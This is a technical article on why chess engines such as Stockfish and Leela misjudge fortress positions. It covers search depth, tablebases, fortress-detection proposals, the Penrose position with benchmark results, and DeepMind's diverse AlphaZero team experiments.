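A Go engine that misjudges a cyclic group can correct the mistake if it searches far enough to see the opponent capture the stones. A chess fortress leads to no such event, because the attacker keeps the extra material and the defender keeps making safe moves. An engine that searches 10, 20 or 40 plies ahead therefore still evaluates the positions it reaches as winning for the attacker.

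### A proof that covers every continuation

Tsvetkov lists drawn positions that engines tend to score as winning in *Endgame fortress handling*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess. In the position below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K is a king, B a bishop and P a pawn). White is a bishop ahead.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  p  .  k  .  .  .  .
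6  p  P  p  .  p  .  p  .
5  P  .  P  p  P  p  P  p
4  .  .  .  P  .  P  .  P
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  B  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

A person can prove in a few steps that White will never win. Every pawn has an enemy pawn directly in front of it, so White has no pawn break (a pawn move that forces a blocked position open). The bishop moves only on dark squares, so it can't attack Black's pawns, which all stand on light squares. It also can't get past the fifth rank, because White's own pawns fill every dark square there.

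The white king has no entry square either. The only gap on the fifth rank is b5, which two black pawns guard. Black's pawns also guard c4, e4 and g4, the squares from which the king could capture something. Black always has a safe waiting move, because White can never attack d7 or e7 and the black king can step between them forever. This argument covers every continuation, however long, so there is no need to calculate any.

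Such arguments are harder when the attacker has more options, and strong players miss fortresses too. Quality Chess' *Chasing the unachievable* describes a 2012 rapid game in which the grandmaster Bologan resigned against Grischuk when giving up the queen would have set up a simple fortress. The post also discusses a second fortress in the same game, which holds only if the white king can't cross the e-file. A reader objected that White could get the king across by giving up the queen for a rook, and that the resulting position would have to be calculated.

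### What an engine calculates instead

Suppose an engine scores the locked position at +3 because White has an extra bishop. It then tries moves for both sides and scores the position at the end of each line. White is still a bishop ahead in all of them, so every line scores about +3 and the search confirms the first estimate.

Engines score a repeated position as a draw, but White can put off repeating for longer than the search looks ahead. The white king can reach 26 squares and the bishop 13, which allows 325 arrangements, since they can't share a square. The black king can reach 13 squares. Counting whose turn it is, the rest of the game can produce only 8,450 different positions. Stockfish can examine that many in far less than a second, so a program that listed them all and looked for a checkmate would prove the draw almost at once. A normal search instead looks for the best score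 a certain number of plies ahead, and reaches the same few thousand positions again and again by different routes.

The Chess Improver's *A Reminder About The Strengths And Limitations Of Chess Engines* contrasts engines, which mostly search forward from the current position, with a person trying to break a fortress, who can first work out what a winning position would have to look like and then check whether any route leads there.

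Misjudging a fortress does the most harm just before it forms. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) discusses a position in which White can capture a queen with a knight, as all the leading programs of the time did. After Black recaptures, the pawns lock together and White, with a queen against a bishop, can't get through. White could have won slowly instead by walking the king and knight around to attack a pawn on the edge of the board. The programs gave up a won game for extra material, as did Arshak Petrosian, who played White in the original game in 1970.

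The defender can go wrong for the same reason. In Rudolph's 1912 problem, White draws by sacrificing the last pieces to lock the pawns. Each sacrifice leaves White further behind in material, and the search ends before the benefit appears. According to ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, people can find the draw, but engines playing White choose another move and lose.

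### How far away the draw is

If the attacker avoids repetition, the game ends under the fifty-move rule. Fifty moves by each player make 100 plies. Let $r$ be the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, and $d$ the number of plies the engine looks ahead. The draw comes within reach when

$$r + d \ge 100$$

A 30-ply search reaches the limit only when $r$ is at least 70, after both players have shuffled their pieces for 35 moves. Every capture or pawn move resets $r$ to zero. The locked position allows neither, so the limit is never more than 100 plies away. In a position where the attacker has three harmless pawn moves in reserve, the attacker can play each one just before the limit and extend the game to about 400 plies, or 200 moves by each player.

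*Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018), a post on the blog of the engine Leela Chess Zero, estimated that traditional engines would have to search at least 80 plies ahead to solve fortresses. A modern engine may search that far in a position as rigid as the one above, because few positions can arise from it. It is much less likely to do so when several pieces and pawns can still move.

### Tablebases work backwards

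Endgame tablebases avoid the problem by starting from the end of the game. The program that builds a tablebase lists every checkmate with a given set of pieces, then finds the positions from which a player can force one of those, and repeats this until it finds no more wins. The remaining positions are draws. They include fortresses, which the program classifies correctly without a definition of a fortress, because no sequence of forced moves leads from one to checkmate. An engine that consults a tablebase will score the corner fortress described earlier, with its two kings, bishop and pawn, as exactly 0.00.

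By 2005, complete tablebases covered all positions with six pieces, counting the kings, and they later reached seven. The locked position has 19 pieces. Each added piece can stand on dozens of squares, which multiplies the number of positions by dozens, so a table of every 19-piece arrangement would be far too large for any computer to store. A table of only the 8,450 positions that can follow from the locked position would be tiny, but most crowded fortresses are less rigid. If the attacker can sacrifice a piece for two pawns, for example, the table must also cover every position that could follow the sacrifice.

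### Scores that stop rising

When a position is really winning, an engine's score usually climbs as it searches deeper, because it finds ways to win more material or promote a pawn. Guid and Bratko proposed detecting fortresses by checking whether the score fails to climb. After the queen capture in their example, the program Rybka put White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. In a fortress, several different moves also tend to have almost the same score, since they all lead to the same aimless play.

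Guid and Bratko tested the idea on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual by the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky, using Rybka and another top program, Houdini. In all 12, both programs' scores levelled off at some depth, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's. The test covered only fortresses, so it doesn't show how often other positions produce flat scores. They give two examples of won positions that do.

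In the first position, White appears unable to get through but can win by sacrificing two of its three remaining pawns. Rybka's scores for the most obvious moves stayed flat. In its normal mode, Rybka didn't recommend the sacrifice even at 30 plies, because an engine spends little time on moves that seem to lose material. Guid and Bratko then had Rybka compute an exact score for every legal move. The winning sacrifice's score started low but rose steadily, and at 17 plies the sacrifice became Rybka's first choice. They therefore suggest that when the scores level off, the user should have the engine examine every move and look for one whose score is still rising. Searching all the moves to 12 plies took less than ten seconds on their computer.

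The second example is the elementary ending of king and rook against king. A 2006 version of Rybka, searching 4 plies or more, gave every winning position the same score of 4.92 unless it could already see the checkmate. The scores did not show which moves made progress, so it moved aimlessly. In 100 games from positions where White could force mate in 16 moves, it failed to win 19 when it searched 10 plies, but won every game when it searched only 2. Later versions did not have this fault, but the example shows that flat scores may come from a poor evaluation rather than a fortress.

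Tsvetkov proposed turning the idea into a rule. An engine would declare a draw in a late endgame if it was more than three pawns ahead and its score hadn't risen by more than half a pawn in the last ten moves. Tsvetkov could think of no exception, but the old Rybka's rook ending would have been one, since the score was above three pawns and did not change. Tsvetkov also came to doubt one of the listed fortresses, a queen against two knights, after noticing that the queen could get in.

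### The price of checking every position

A program could also look for fortresses directly. In the same thread, H. G. Muller argued that most of the listed positions have features that engines already compute, such as bishops on opposite colours, a trapped king or more than six interlocked pawns. An engine could run a slower analysis only when one of these features appeared. Muller thought it could then recognise the draws without looking ahead.

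One reader of *Chasing the unachievable* was less hopeful and pointed out that engines are strong because they score each position crudely and very fast. To prove a fortress, a program would have to guess which areas of the board are closed off, check the guess and confirm that the attacker can't win without entering them. The reader, who was not a programmer, thought these steps would make evaluation about ten times slower. Running them only when a trigger suggested a fortress would save time, but a crude trigger would miss many fortresses or go off too often, and a sophisticated one would itself be slow. Another reader thought that checking for a few well-known fortresses would take a fast computer very little time.

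### Changes have to win games

Stockfish's developers settle such questions by playing games. Their testing system, Fishtest, sends each proposed change to volunteers' computers, which play the modified engine against the current one. According to the release notes for Stockfish 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes, kept the best 200, and ran roughly a billion test games in a year. The gains are small. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on a new network design for chess, reports that 14 months of work between Stockfish 16 and 17 added around 46 Elo points.

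The tests use a method that Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains. The tester chooses two possible gains in strength, a low one $x$ and a high one $y$, and after each batch of games computes

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_i \ln \frac{P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{gain} = y)}{P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{gain} = x)}$$

The change passes if the total reaches +2.94, meaning the results fit the high gain 19 times better than the low one, and fails if the total reaches −2.94. A change normally has to pass in short games first and then in longer ones.

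A hypothetical example shows why fortress detection struggles under this rule. Suppose it saves half a point in one game per thousand, which is worth about 0.35 Elo. Stockfish's developers have used a test with a low gain of 0.5 Elo and a high gain of 4.5 Elo. The change would fail that test at least 95% of the time, even if it did not slow the engine. Self-play probably makes useful cases rarer still, because an opponent that scores fortresses as lost is unlikely to steer toward one.

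People who follow Stockfish commonly say that fortress detection has never been worthwhile, and some evidence supports this. Tsvetkov recalls that a proposed change, which gradually lowered the score after 30 moves without progress, failed. Tsvetkov expected the ten-move rule to lose up to half an Elo point as well, and wanted it mainly so that engines would look less foolish.

Developers who don't need every change to gain strength have done more to handle fortresses. Chess Programming Wiki's *Crystal* describes a Stockfish variant that Joseph Ellis released in 2019, which is meant for solving difficult problems and includes fortress detection. According to *Crystal Update* (Ellis and MikeB, 2020), Ellis was still adjusting that code the following spring. The developer of Sting, another variant, wrote in Tsvetkov's thread that in many positions it finds sacrifices that lead to a fortress.

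### What Stockfish does about shuffling

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337* (2019) reproduces developer Stéphane Nicolet's description of a change that helps with fortresses and did pass testing. It lowered Stockfish's endgame scores as the fifty-move count rose, bringing them closer to a draw in fortresses. Earlier in the game, it also made Stockfish more likely to push a pawn or exchange a piece after a few aimless moves with an advantage, so the engine explored the consequences sooner. The modified engine won 5,080 short games and lost 4,805, then won 5,171 longer games and lost 4,911, with the rest drawn.

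Stockfish still had a rule of this kind in November 2025. syzygy and Whittington (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quote the line of code, which amounts to

$$v' = v\left(1 - \frac{r}{212}\right)$$

where $v$ is the original score and $r$ the count of quiet plies. A score of +6 drops to about +4.9 after 20 quiet moves by each side, +3.7 after 40 and +3.2 at the limit, where the true value is 0.00. An earlier version reduced the score all the way to zero, but automatic tuning changed this to roughly half, and later rounds of tuning left it there. The poster syzygy suggests that a steeper reduction might rush the engine when it is slowly improving its position, or interfere too much with normal play. Whittington adds that when the count is already at 80 or 90, a few milliseconds of search will reach the limit and bring the score to zero.

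In the same thread, Althoff (2025), who wrote another engine, describes a stronger reduction that begins after 40 quiet plies and leaves a tenth of the score at 100 plies. Althoff says this is more about style than Elo.

Stockfish 19, the 2026 version, removed a second, smaller network that Stockfish 16.1 had introduced to score easily decided positions quickly. Fortresses with a large material difference look like such positions, so the smaller network may have scored many of them. According to the release notes, removing it helped in positions where it had done badly, but the notes don't specify which positions and don't mention fortresses or the fifty-move rule.

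### How the error differs from the one in Go

KataGo misjudges a cyclic group, even though the group's status can be determined from the current position, because its value network has learned something false about such groups. This error can persist through very deep search. In a fortress, a chess engine usually counts the material correctly but wrongly evaluates it as enough to win eventually. Searching deeper doesn't correct this until the search is deep enough to reach a draw.

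The difference is smaller than it was when programmers set piece values by hand. Stockfish's network now learns what material is worth, and extra material nearly always wins. The network trains on Leela's scores, so if Leela overrates the side with more material in a fortress, Stockfish's network probably learns to do the same.

Leela's version of Monte Carlo tree search has not solved the problem either. Guid and Bratko thought in 2012 that Monte Carlo tree search might be able to detect fortresses, though nobody had shown it. The older form of that search played many partly random games to the end, and in a fortress a large share of them might have been drawn. AlphaZero-style engines use a value network's estimate instead of those games. In a 2018 post, the Leela Chess Zero project gave this as the reason Leela handled fortresses as badly as traditional engines, but expected that neural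 networks could learn to recognise them with enough training games.

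## How engines score fortresses in test positions and games

In March 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published a chess position composed to mislead engines, as part of the launch of an institute that studies how human thought differs from computation. Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* (2017) that after five minutes Stockfish 8 still scored the position as 28 pawns in Black's favour, although it is a draw.

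### The Penrose position

White, shown in capital letters as before, is to move (Q is a queen and R a rook).

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

By the usual piece values, Black is 29 pawns ahead, but only the three black bishops can move. Black's own pieces and pawns block every move by the queen and rooks. Each black pawn has a piece or another pawn directly in front of it. The white pawn on c6 guards b7, the only empty square beside the black king.

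White has seven legal moves. The three pawn moves all lose. Two capture a rook, which lets the black queen out, and the third advances the c6 pawn, which then no longer guards b7. The other four moves take the king to light squares and all draw, as Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diversifying AI*, a Google DeepMind paper on teams of AlphaZero players.

From then on, White only has to keep the king on light squares and avoid moving the pawns. Black's three bishops all move on dark squares, so they can never check a king on a light square or attack White's pawns, which also stand on light squares. The only empty light square that Black guards is b7, so the white king always has a light square to move to. Offering a bishop doesn't help Black, because White never has to take it.

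White can win only with Black's help. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives a line it calls a "pointless helpmate", in which Black moves the bishops out of the way while the white king walks up the board to support the c-pawn.

### Sixty-three plies without progress

Engines' scores for the position stay close to the material count. ChessBase reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 ahead at a depth of 34 plies.

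Dann Corbit posted two longer searches in zenpawn's 2017 forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*. One engine, unnamed in the log, reached 63 plies after 11 minutes and 592 million positions. Its score was −27.98 at every depth from 17 plies on. Komodo 10's score moved further from a draw, from about −29 to −33. Neither search came near the 100 plies needed to reach a fifty-move draw.

The Penrose Institute claimed in its announcement that the three bishops would force a computer into a search beyond all the computing power on Earth. That is true only of a search that treats every sequence of moves as new. If White follows the drawing plan, the king has 23 available squares and the bishops have 2,600 possible arrangements, so at most 119,600 positions can arise, counting whose turn it is. In the forum thread, H. G. Muller described the problem as three bishops against a king and estimated that a program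 could build a tablebase for it in about a tenth of a second.

Evert, another contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, thought the fortress was not very interesting because Black's trapped pieces can't move at all. It would be more complicated if they could still move around behind the wall.

### Changing the idle pieces

Zahavy's team added, removed and replaced pieces in the position and noted how a web version of Stockfish scored the new positions. In the variations below, White still has only a king and four pawns, and the true result is always a draw. Material leads are calculated with the usual piece values.

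| Black's trapped pieces | Free bishops | Added pawns | Black's lead, in pawns | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Queen and two rooks | 1 | 0 | 23 | Correct |
| Queen and two rooks | 1 | 3 | 26 | Correct |
| Queen and two rooks | 1 | 4 | 27 | Wrong |
| Queen and two rooks | 2 | 0 | 26 | Wrong |
| Three rooks | 1 | 0 | 19 | Correct |
| Three rooks | 2 | 0 | 22 | Wrong |
| Three rooks | 3 | 0 | 25 | Wrong |

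The positions in the second and third rows differ by one black pawn, which changed a correct verdict of a draw to an incorrect verdict. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines start to misjudge positions above some threshold of material. The extra pawn is Black's ninth, so that position could never occur in a game.

The number of free bishops explains the other rows better than a material threshold does, since Stockfish misjudged a lead of 22 pawns but correctly judged one of 26. With one bishop, the drawing plan leads to at most 1,196 positions, so a search soon runs into repetitions whatever Black does. A second bishop raises the maximum to 14,950. The ninth pawn may have a similar effect, because it gives Black more pawn moves that restart the fifty-move count. Fritz 13 followed the same pattern when ChessBase removed bishops from the original position. It found the draw in seconds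 with one bishop left, but not in a reasonable time with two.

The size of the lead may still matter. In another variation, both sides have three bishops and Black is only 12 pawns ahead. Stockfish correctly evaluated it as a draw, even though six bishops could move.

A second position by Penrose, also in the set, gives clearer evidence against a pure material threshold. Black's king, a knight and two bishops are confined to a corner with one free square, while a third bishop moves freely outside. When the researchers put a black rook on the free square, Stockfish recognised the draw more easily, although the rook increased Black's material lead by the equivalent of five pawns. With the rook there, none of the pieces in the corner could move, which made stalemate more likely. A second bishop outside the corner made the draw harder to recognise.

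Stockfish also made other kinds of errors. When the researchers gave White nine bishops, all on light squares, Stockfish scored the position as winning for White, although neither side could break through. In a variation of the second Penrose position, White is nine pawns behind but, according to the researchers, can win by capturing a pawn with the king and promoting one of its own. Stockfish scored this position as a draw. The position has 17 pieces, too many for any tablebase to confirm the researchers' answer.

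These evaluations don't reliably show what Stockfish can do at full strength. The researchers say the web version was weaker, and don't give its search depth. In one position it scored Black as winning even though White had a forced checkmate in five moves, which a full-strength engine would normally find almost at once.

### Scores on 53 positions

The team ran a more controlled test on 53 positions it calls the Penrose set. Of these, 29 are the two Penrose positions and their variations, and the rest are other fortresses and blocked positions. Many are transfer tests, which add idle pieces to a position without changing the result. After searching, the engine estimates the result on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. It passes if its estimate is within a set margin of the true result, regardless of which move it chooses.

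The researchers tested two versions of Stockfish and Crystal, the Stockfish variant with fortress detection, on 16 processor threads.

| Engine | Solved with 2 minutes per position | Solved with 20 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |

The DeepMind team of AlphaZero players solved about 50% of the positions with its longest search. Stockfish 15, which evaluates positions with a neural network, did much better than Stockfish 8, which used handwritten rules, and gained more from extra time. Crystal solved nearly as many positions in 2 minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20, but only one more than Stockfish 15 when both had 20 minutes. Crystal's advantage may come partly from its fortress detection and partly from other changes, since it also skips fewer moves during search.

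All three engines scored worse than a program that answered "draw" every time. Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so that program would solve 87% of them. The results show that engines miss many draws, but the set is a weak test of whether a program can tell a fortress from a similar position that is winning. An engine could improve its score by lowering its estimates whenever a position looked blocked.

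The percentages also don't measure how often engines misjudge fortresses in real games, because people collected and composed these positions specifically to fool computers. Other well-known collections have the same bias. For *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* (2021), Copeland selected cases where a strong player grasps the idea quickly but an engine has to search very deeply. Copeland warns that results vary with the engine and the search depth, and that some modern engines may solve the positions with enough time and hardware.

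### Right moves with wrong scores

An engine playing White in the Penrose position will probably draw despite its score, as Corbit's logs illustrate. At a depth of one ply, the unnamed engine chose to capture the rook on a4, which appears to win material. At two plies, its search included the queen's recapture, and it chose a king move, as it did at every greater depth. Komodo stopped choosing the capture at four plies, and at 15 it found that taking the other rook would let Black force checkmate.

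The engines only had to score the king moves higher than the pawn moves to choose correctly, so it did not matter that every score was wrong by about 28 pawns. Datta, a chess columnist, wrote in *CHESS#1244* (2017) that any computer defending White would play flawlessly while rating its own position as lost.

One contributor to the forum thread called the position a bad test because all four king moves draw. It tests an engine's evaluation well, but playing it correctly is very easy. ChessBase prefers an older study in which White, as in Rudolph's problem, has to sacrifice material to reach a fortress. Engines playing White in that study choose the wrong plan and lose.

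The wrong score can lead an engine playing Black to give up a draw. Futility Closet's *Black and White 256* (2020) quotes Penrose's account of what happened when readers tried the position on their computers. Fritz and Stockfish played correctly and drew, although they scored Black as likely to win. Some programs on low skill settings avoided repeating the position, gave up their bishops one after another, and eventually allowed White's c-pawn to become a queen. Penrose adds that this took trickery and a great deal of patience. Rybka made a similar mistake in its 2008 loss to Nakamura. Copeland writes that it sacrificed a pawn to avoid an approaching draw under the fifty-move rule.

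### Endings with known results

Tablebases can be used to test moves on a much larger scale. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines' moves with tablebase results in 18.4 million positions. These came from 17 kinds of ending with three to five pieces, counting the kings. They included every distinct legal position from the three- and four-piece endings and a 1% sample from the five-piece endings.

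A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The test excluded positions that were already lost, where no move can make the result worse. The engines, Stockfish 15.1 and Leela Chess Zero 0.29, first chose moves without search.

| Engine | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish | 1.47% | 1.67% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 1.32% | 1.07% |

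Error rates vary widely between endings. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, Stockfish chose a losing move 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish failed in 0.26% of the won positions, but in 87% of those failures White was already attacking the pawn. Sadmine and colleagues point out that people usually capture the pawn in such positions.

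The team then let both engines search 400 positions per move on four sets where their results had clearly differed. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still did better. Most of the errors therefore came from using the networks alone, and a normal search would correct them.

The study provides little evidence about fortresses, because it measured playing errors, not evaluation errors. An engine could score every drawn position as a win and still make no playing errors, as long as it never chose a losing move. The endings also contain too few pieces for a wall of pawns. Leela's lower error rate in draws is at most a hint that its network handles fortresses better than Stockfish's does.

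The study also ran both engines at 2,850 Elo, the highest rating that Stockfish's adjustable strength setting offered. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of chess pieces, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. The two rating scales may not be quite comparable, but the study did not test Stockfish at full strength.

### A fortress in a game between engines

Tests on composed positions don't show whether a strong engine can recognise a fortress that arises in play and steer towards it. Earlier Leela networks had mixed results even on prepared positions. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson added or removed pieces in known fortresses and tested several Leela networks on the resulting positions. After a million simulations, the best network still hadn't solved them all. In many cases Leela had barely explored the right move, and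 in others it found the move but misjudged the position.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a more impressive case from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, a tournament between engines. Leela, using a 190-million-parameter transformer network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained, had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew.

At one point in the game, Leela could hold the draw only by moving its king to g7. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions there and scored itself seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that a score of +3 means a winning chance of over 99%.

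They later gave the same position to a larger network, CF-240M, without any search. It assigned the drawing move a probability of 92.8%. It estimated that Leela's side had a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing, for an expected score of about 0.40. A draw is worth 0.5, so the network still somewhat underrated Leela's side. It would nonetheless have passed Zahavy's test even with the stricter margin of 0.1, whereas Stockfish would have fallen far short after searching 11 billion positions.

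CF-240M learned from 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, and nobody gave it a definition of a fortress. Self-play can therefore teach a network to recognise at least some fortresses. This partly confirms the Leela project's 2018 prediction that neural networks could learn fortresses from enough games.

Stockfish probably made a playing error in the game as well as an evaluation error. Once the fortress was in place, Stockfish could no longer win, so the high score did no further harm. But if Leela's position was lost earlier on, Stockfish must have made at least one move that gave up the win. Monroe and Chalmers don't identify that move. An engine that scores the fortress as +7 is unlikely to avoid it.

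They also describe a game from an earlier championship in which Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook behind White's own pawns. The rook stayed on the board but could do almost nothing, much like the black pieces in Penrose's position. Leela won the game, but Stockfish's score turned in Leela's favour only several moves after the rook was trapped, even though Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions.

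The researchers also ran a small transfer test here. CF-240M gave the trapping move a probability of 37% and put Black's winning chances at 40.3%. They then removed the white pawn on b2, without which the rook can't be trapped. Although Black had gained a pawn, the probability of the trapping move fell to 4.8% and Black's estimated winning chances to 17.1%. In this position, the network gave more weight to the trapped rook than to the extra pawn.

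The network's own developers chose these examples, which don't show how many fortresses it misses or how many winning positions it mistakes for fortresses. CF-240M didn't play in either game, though it came from the same line of training.

No one appears to have published a test of Stockfish 18 or 19, or of Leela's newest transformers, on a large set of fortresses. *Chessformer* reports that Leela with a 191-million-parameter transformer finished first in several elite tournaments that included Stockfish. But tournament results measure overall strength, and fortresses decide few games. A better test would pair each fortress with a near copy in which the attacker can break through, so an engine couldn't score well by calling every blocked position a draw.

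## Teams of diverse AlphaZero players

An engine that learns from self-play trains only on the kinds of positions that its own style produces. If fortresses seldom arise in those games, more games in the same style won't improve its judgment of them much. Players with other styles would reach other positions, so one of them might correctly judge a fortress that the rest misjudge. Zahavy and colleagues tested this idea in chess with AZdb, a team of up to ten AlphaZero players that learn to play differently from one another.

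### Ten players in one network

AZdb is a single neural network that takes as input the board and a label identifying which player it should be. The label is a list of ten numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that player's place. The players share every weight, but the label changes the network's outputs, so each player can propose a different move in the same position and give a different estimate of who will win.

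AZdb played the same total number of training games as the ordinary AlphaZero it was compared with, but divided them evenly among its ten players, so each played about a tenth as many. The full team took a week to train. For many side experiments, the researchers used a weaker five-player version that trained in less than a day.

### A reward for putting pieces on different squares

The label alone wouldn't make the players differ, since the network could learn to ignore it. The researchers therefore rewarded each player for placing its pieces differently from the player most similar to it. The reward for player $i$ in a given position is

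$$r_i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\,\phi \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a list of how often each type of piece stands on each square in player $i$'s games, and $\psi_j$ is the same list for the most similar player. The lists also record how often each side can still castle (a special move that shelters the king beside a rook). $d$ is the distance between the two lists, $\ell$ is the target distance the researchers choose, and $\phi$ describes the current position in the same format.

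In an invented example, player 5 has a white bishop on g2 in 30% of its positions, and the most similar player has one there in 10%. Each position with a bishop on g2 adds 0.2 to the product on the right. If the two players are half the target distance apart, the bracket equals 7/8 and the bishop contributes 0.175. At the target distance the bracket is zero, and the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond that distance the bracket is negative, which pulls the styles back together and discourages moves that are merely odd.

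For every player except player 0, the total reward is a weighted average of this bonus and the result of the game. Player 0 gets no bonus and is trained only to win. For the other players, the network learns to predict future bonuses as well as results, and the search adds the two predictions when it compares moves.

The players developed different habits. Player 5 tends to advance the g-pawn and put its bishop on g2, while player 3 castles later than most and sometimes on the opposite side. Across 3,233 standard opening positions, the ten players between them chose an average of 2.45 different moves when they searched 400 positions per move, as in training. When they searched 100,000, the average fell to 1.65, so deep search removes much of the variety.

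### Varying the opponents

The players also train against each other. Each player faces only itself and players with lower numbers, so player 0 plays only itself. A program called a matchmaker records the results between players and chooses each player's opponents. It favours a mixture of opponents that is hard to exploit, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Zahavy and colleagues compared this matchmaker with five others, including plain self-play and random pairing. None was consistently better on the puzzles, and they call their final choice arbitrary. They suggest that clever matchmaking helps little in chess because strength in the game is largely transitive.

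### Choosing one player's move

When AZdb faces a puzzle, every player runs its own search and returns a move with an estimate of its value. The team then uses a rule to choose among these moves. The simplest rule picks the move with the highest estimate. The rule used for most of the puzzle results first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate, which is larger for moves the search has examined less. A third rule picks the lowest of the estimates that are close to the highest, to guard against overconfidence.

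The researchers also report how many puzzles at least one team member solved. No rule for choosing among the members could solve more, and matching that number in practice would require already knowing the answers.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two measures differ. Estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In position 1, White is far behind and can draw only by locking the pawns. Position 2 resembles Petrosian's 1970 game, in which taking the queen lets the opponent build a fortress, but a slow king walk wins.

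| Player | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Captures a rook, −0.8 | Takes the queen, +0.8 |
| B | Captures a rook, −0.7 | Walks the king, +0.5 |
| C | Locks the pawns, 0.0 | Takes the queen, +0.7 |

On average, a player solves a third of these positions, and no player solves both. But each position has a player who solves it, so the team could score up to 100% by choosing the right player for each one. Choosing the move with the highest estimate selects C's correct move in position 1 but A's mistake in position 2, which scores 50%. A majority vote would get both wrong.

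The highest-estimate rule works when the defender is to move, because a player that recognizes the fortress gives the defender a higher estimate than the other players do. When the attacker is to move, that player's estimate is lower than the others', so the rule would tend to pick a player that has misjudged the position. The side with the extra material is to move in many of the positions on which Zahavy's team tested AZdb.

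### Results on the puzzles

The Penrose set, on which Stockfish and Crystal were also tested, scores only the estimate of the result. In the 15 puzzles of the Challenge set, a solver has to find every correct move. In nine of those puzzles, including Rudolph's 1912 problem, one side has to save a draw, usually by building a fortress. The other two sets are much larger and easier. One contains difficult puzzles from games on the website Lichess, and the other, the Strategic Test Suite, tests long-term planning.

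The table gives the results with 100 million simulations per player, the most that fitted in the computer's memory.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | Single AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's own choice | At least one member |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |

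Zahavy and colleagues write in their abstract that AZdb solves twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero. By these figures, the upper limit on the Challenge set is about 1.8 times AlphaZero's score, and the score from the team's own choice is 1.4 times AlphaZero's. Since the set has 15 puzzles, the 1.4 ratio means the team solves about two more than AlphaZero.

The selection rule did not improve results on the two sets that contain fortresses. Player 0, which gets no reward for being different, did exactly as well as the whole team on the Challenge set and very slightly better on the Penrose set. Selection worked better on ordinary puzzles. On another set of hard positions, from the TalkChess forum, player 0 solved 68.4% and the team solved 77.6% using the selection rule. At least one member found the solution in 84.2% of the positions.

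The team solved 29 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set, counting any position that at least one member solved, while player 0 alone averaged about 27. (The paper's main text gives an upper limit of 56.6%, or 30 positions.) If the players' errors were unrelated, and each of the other nine solved only 10% of the positions, the team would be expected to solve about 81%. The players therefore mostly fail on the same positions. No member solved the other 24 Penrose positions or seven of the 15 Challenge puzzles.

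### More search and more attempts

With one million simulations instead of 100 million, the team's own choice solved 41.5% of the Penrose set, and 43.4% of the puzzles were solved by at least one member. A single AlphaZero solved 40.9%, so diversity made almost no difference with this much search. On the Challenge set, the team's choice solved 17.8%, compared with 28.9% for AlphaZero.

A team of ten gets ten attempts at each puzzle, which could raise its score even if the players were identical. The researchers checked for this on the Lichess puzzles by letting player 0 search several times with different random seeds. A diverse team with as many players as player 0 had searches solved more puzzles at every search budget, both when the team had to choose one answer and when a correct answer from any member counted. The gain was largest at 625 simulations per move, close to the 400 used in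 training.

At test time, the team gained less from having several players when it searched only for the best result, without the bonus for unusual placement.

These experiments are good evidence that diversity helps with difficult positions from ordinary games, but much weaker evidence that it helps with fortresses, where the extra players solved few positions that player 0 had missed.

### A specialist for each opening

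The team gained more in complete games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose 74 opening positions that favoured one side, to reduce draws. Each AZdb player played both sides of every opening against AlphaZero, and the researchers repeated this with 500 random seeds. Every move used 400 simulations, which took about a tenth of a second.

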